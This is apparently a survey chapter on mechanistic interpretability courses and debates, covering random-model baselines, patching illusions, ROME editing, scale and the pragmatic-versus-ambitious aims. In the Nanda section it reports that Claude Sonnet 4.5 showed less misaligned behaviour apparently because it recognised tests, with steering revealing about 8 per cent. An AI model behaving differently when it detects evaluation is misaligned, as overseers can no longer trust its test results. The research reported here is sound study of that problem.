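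Another way to run the comparison is to randomise the language model instead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then tried to use the description to pick out the tokens that activated it. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar. This may be because text is already made up of rare, meaningful units, which a random network largely preserves.

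Features in random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The autoencoders were therefore picking up something the trained models had learned, but the average score didn't show it.

Wallace's students at Northeastern read evidence about untrained transformers alongside the original work on autoencoders. DFKI's reading list includes papers for and against using autoencoders to steer models.

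### A successful patch locates a mechanism

In the Eiffel Tower exercise, the student replaces a whole activation and the answer changes to "Paris". The student can fairly safely infer that this activation carried information about the landmark. This kind of inference is riskier when a researcher uses an algorithm such as distributed alignment search to look for one direction within an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the search can succeed by creating a route that the model doesn't normally use.

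Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so in an unpatched run the third unit alone determines the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the runs differ by 4 in the first unit. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units adds half of that difference to each of them. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the patch did not change the third unit.

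They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. The table gives the drop in the logit difference when they patched from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order. A drop of 100 per cent removes the model's preference for the right name, and a larger drop reverses it.

| What they patched in layer 8 | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
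| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of the second effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they had other evidence that the model uses it.

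#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included three instructors of Stanford's CS 221M, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a good direction will have a disconnected part. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit's direction is the right one. When Wu and colleagues removed its disconnected part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5 on the same inputs, so the right direction would fail the test.

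The output is 1.8 only because removing part of the direction shortened it and Wu and colleagues didn't rescale it. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length one, and restoring that length brings the output back to 5. The supposedly illusory diagonal also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than the right direction's 1.8. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so the reply's broader point holds. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the units swap roles. They thought it was meaningful in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

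Wu and colleagues argued that if a direction found in GPT-2 changes 4.2 per cent of answers, the search for it failed. Their own studies often found much higher rates, around 85 per cent in one case. Makelov and colleagues preferred to measure the logit difference because several components usually share a task, and three that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer.

Both measures are defensible, so it makes sense to report both. The comparison with the whole MLP is more persuasive than either side's terminology. It takes one extra patch, and a student who ran it would see at once that the direction was odd. The later work on parasite features described above suggests that the problem goes beyond GPT-2 small.

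Jia's students at USC read a paper on patching illusions together with a published reply, and Wallace gave a session to interpretability illusions.

### Locating a fact shows where to edit it

The paper that introduced ROME, which is on all five full reading lists, first locates a fact in a model and then changes it. Students could easily conclude that a successful edit confirms where the fact is stored. Peter Hase and his co-authors tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing*, using 652 facts that the 2021 model GPT-J recalled correctly.

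For each fact, they measured how strong the causal tracing effect was at a given layer and how well ROME worked there. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved. For example, an edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If tracing finds the right place to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there.

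At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit, yet the edits worked anyway.

Edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 per cent. But the conclusion also held with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. And if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there.

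Hase and his co-authors then looked for a version of the editing task in which causal tracing would predict success. In the most favourable version, they added noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, and edited the model to give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing did predict success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

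Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. Causal tracing could still be right about where information passes through the model, even if edits also work in other layers.

At DFKI, Ostermann and al Ghussin list this paper next to the original. At Tel Aviv it is optional reading, so some students will have seen only the original argument.

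### Small models stand in for large ones

ARENA's circuit exercises use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that runs on almost any computer. This makes it practical for teaching, but students may assume that their findings will hold for much larger models.

Some evidence suggests that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual attention heads could gain or lose a role during training, but the overall algorithm tended to stay the same, and similar algorithms appeared at different model sizes. Researchers also first found circular representations in tiny networks trained only on modular arithmetic, and Engels and colleagues later found models with 7 and 8 billion parameters using circular representations of weekdays for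 a similar purpose.

Evaluation methods may generalise less well from small models to large ones than circuits do. In 2023, Bricken and co-workers found that automated interpretability scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for randomised models at 70 million parameters, but the gap narrowed in larger models. A student who validated the score on a small model would therefore have trusted it on larger ones, where it is less able to distinguish trained models from random ones.

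Some behaviour can't be studied in a small model. In Northeastern's pun experiment, earlier puns had a clear effect only in models with at least 70 billion parameters, so a circuit for that effect would have to be found in one of those larger models.

The consistency of circuits across a fortyfold range of model sizes is encouraging, but none of these studies tests models as large as the leading systems of 2026. Neural Mechanics comes closest to teaching this problem, because it gives students access to very large models and includes tests at other scales in the week 9 project work.

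### The field began around 2020

Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that popular guides and tutorials, including material by Nanda, often start their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who follows such a guide will learn the methods without the arguments that earlier researchers had about them.

The late date is partly justified, because the name was new in 2020 and the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact. But much of the rest is older. Barez and colleagues describe how Elman used principal component analysis in 1991 to track a recurrent network's hidden states word by word through a sentence. Students in Neural Mechanics use the same technique on puns. In 1992, Giles and co-workers extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which resembles the search for circuits. Sparse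 autoencoders build on sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to explain cells in the visual cortex.

Forgetting this history delayed the use of random baselines for sparse autoencoders. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular saliency maps looked much the same for trained and untrained networks, and Zhang and Bowman compared probes on trained representations with probes on random ones. Sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023, but apart from the test on one-layer transformers, this kind of check came only in 2025, when Heap and colleagues ran it across a range of model sizes. By then, researchers had published many autoencoders whose scores lacked such a baseline.

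Mueller's course in Boston does the most to correct the impression, because its first six weeks mainly cover older work. The main papers in the Tel Aviv course are nearly all recent, though the student in the archaeologist role goes back to an earlier one. Jia's stricter version of the role required a paper that the day's reading had not cited, which is better practice for noticing what a research community has overlooked.

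### Full reverse engineering is the goal

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic defined mechanistic interpretability as trying to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Students learn the same aim from exercises on the indirect object circuit. They take one behaviour apart, and it then seems that the rest of the model could be explained by repeating the same kind of work.

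In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team at Google DeepMind had given up this approach. The team would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have a testable result. He called on more researchers to do the same.

His main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Subtracting a vector can have other effects, so the 8 per cent is not an exact measure of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. But the increase showed that the zero was unreliable, and the researchers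 found this without reverse engineering the model.

Nanda also drew on his team's mistakes. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few features, without knowing how much error was acceptable. It learned more by testing them on a task. The team had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

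#### The case for the ambitious aim

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future systems will differ from present ones, and that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

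Gao disputes that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature with its written explanation, or remove everything outside a circuit, and measure how much worse the model gets. On the strictest measures he can think of, every existing method scores zero, so there is plenty of room for progress. He points to recent circuits that need only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The indirect object circuit has more than 1,600 channels (26 heads with 64 each) and leaves out the MLPs. He admits that the comparison is harder because his team trained new models to be sparse instead of explaining an existing one.

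One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The reader argued that answering a single question with certainty would take nearly as much detail, because one would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. On this view, someone who settles for good but incomplete evidence is already doing pragmatic work. The reader liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue.

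The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what should count as success, and less about which projects to fund. Nanda's demand for a testable task is more useful for a student with one term, because the student can quickly see when an idea has failed. Gao's argument is stronger for a research group that can wait longer for results, especially if the models it eventually wants to understand don't exist yet. Barez and colleagues list both aims among six orientations in the field and don't define the field by either.

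Of the university courses, Wallace's seminar on actionable interpretability is the closest to Nanda's position. BlueDot's online course also assigns a post sceptical of most proposed uses of interpretability.

### Does a network have one correct description?

Reverse engineering a program makes sense partly because somebody wrote its source code, but nobody wrote source code for what a neural network learns. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often assume there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and that philosophers of science can help them examine this assumption.

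Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals. None of these levels is the only real one, and the best choice depends on what they want to explain. Williams and colleagues think the same may be true of neural networks. A larger sparse autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and researchers tend to treat this splitting as a defect. But if there is no single correct set of features, the broad feature and the narrow ones may be useful for different purposes.

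They also separate two meanings of "feature". The vehicle is the thing inside the model, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as Monday. The weekday circle is a fact about the vehicle, but the dispute over it is about content, namely whether the model represents continuous time or just seven days. The shape alone couldn't settle that, so Gupta and colleagues had to find out which activations occur in real text and how the model responds to activations between those for the seven days.

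Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard is sensible, but its value depends on the tests used to apply it. The handicapped autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues did as well as trained ones at targeted edits, so by that test alone, a nearly random set of features would describe the model as well as a learned set. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs another test that the nearly random set would fail, such as predicting what the model will do with inputs that weren't used to build the description.
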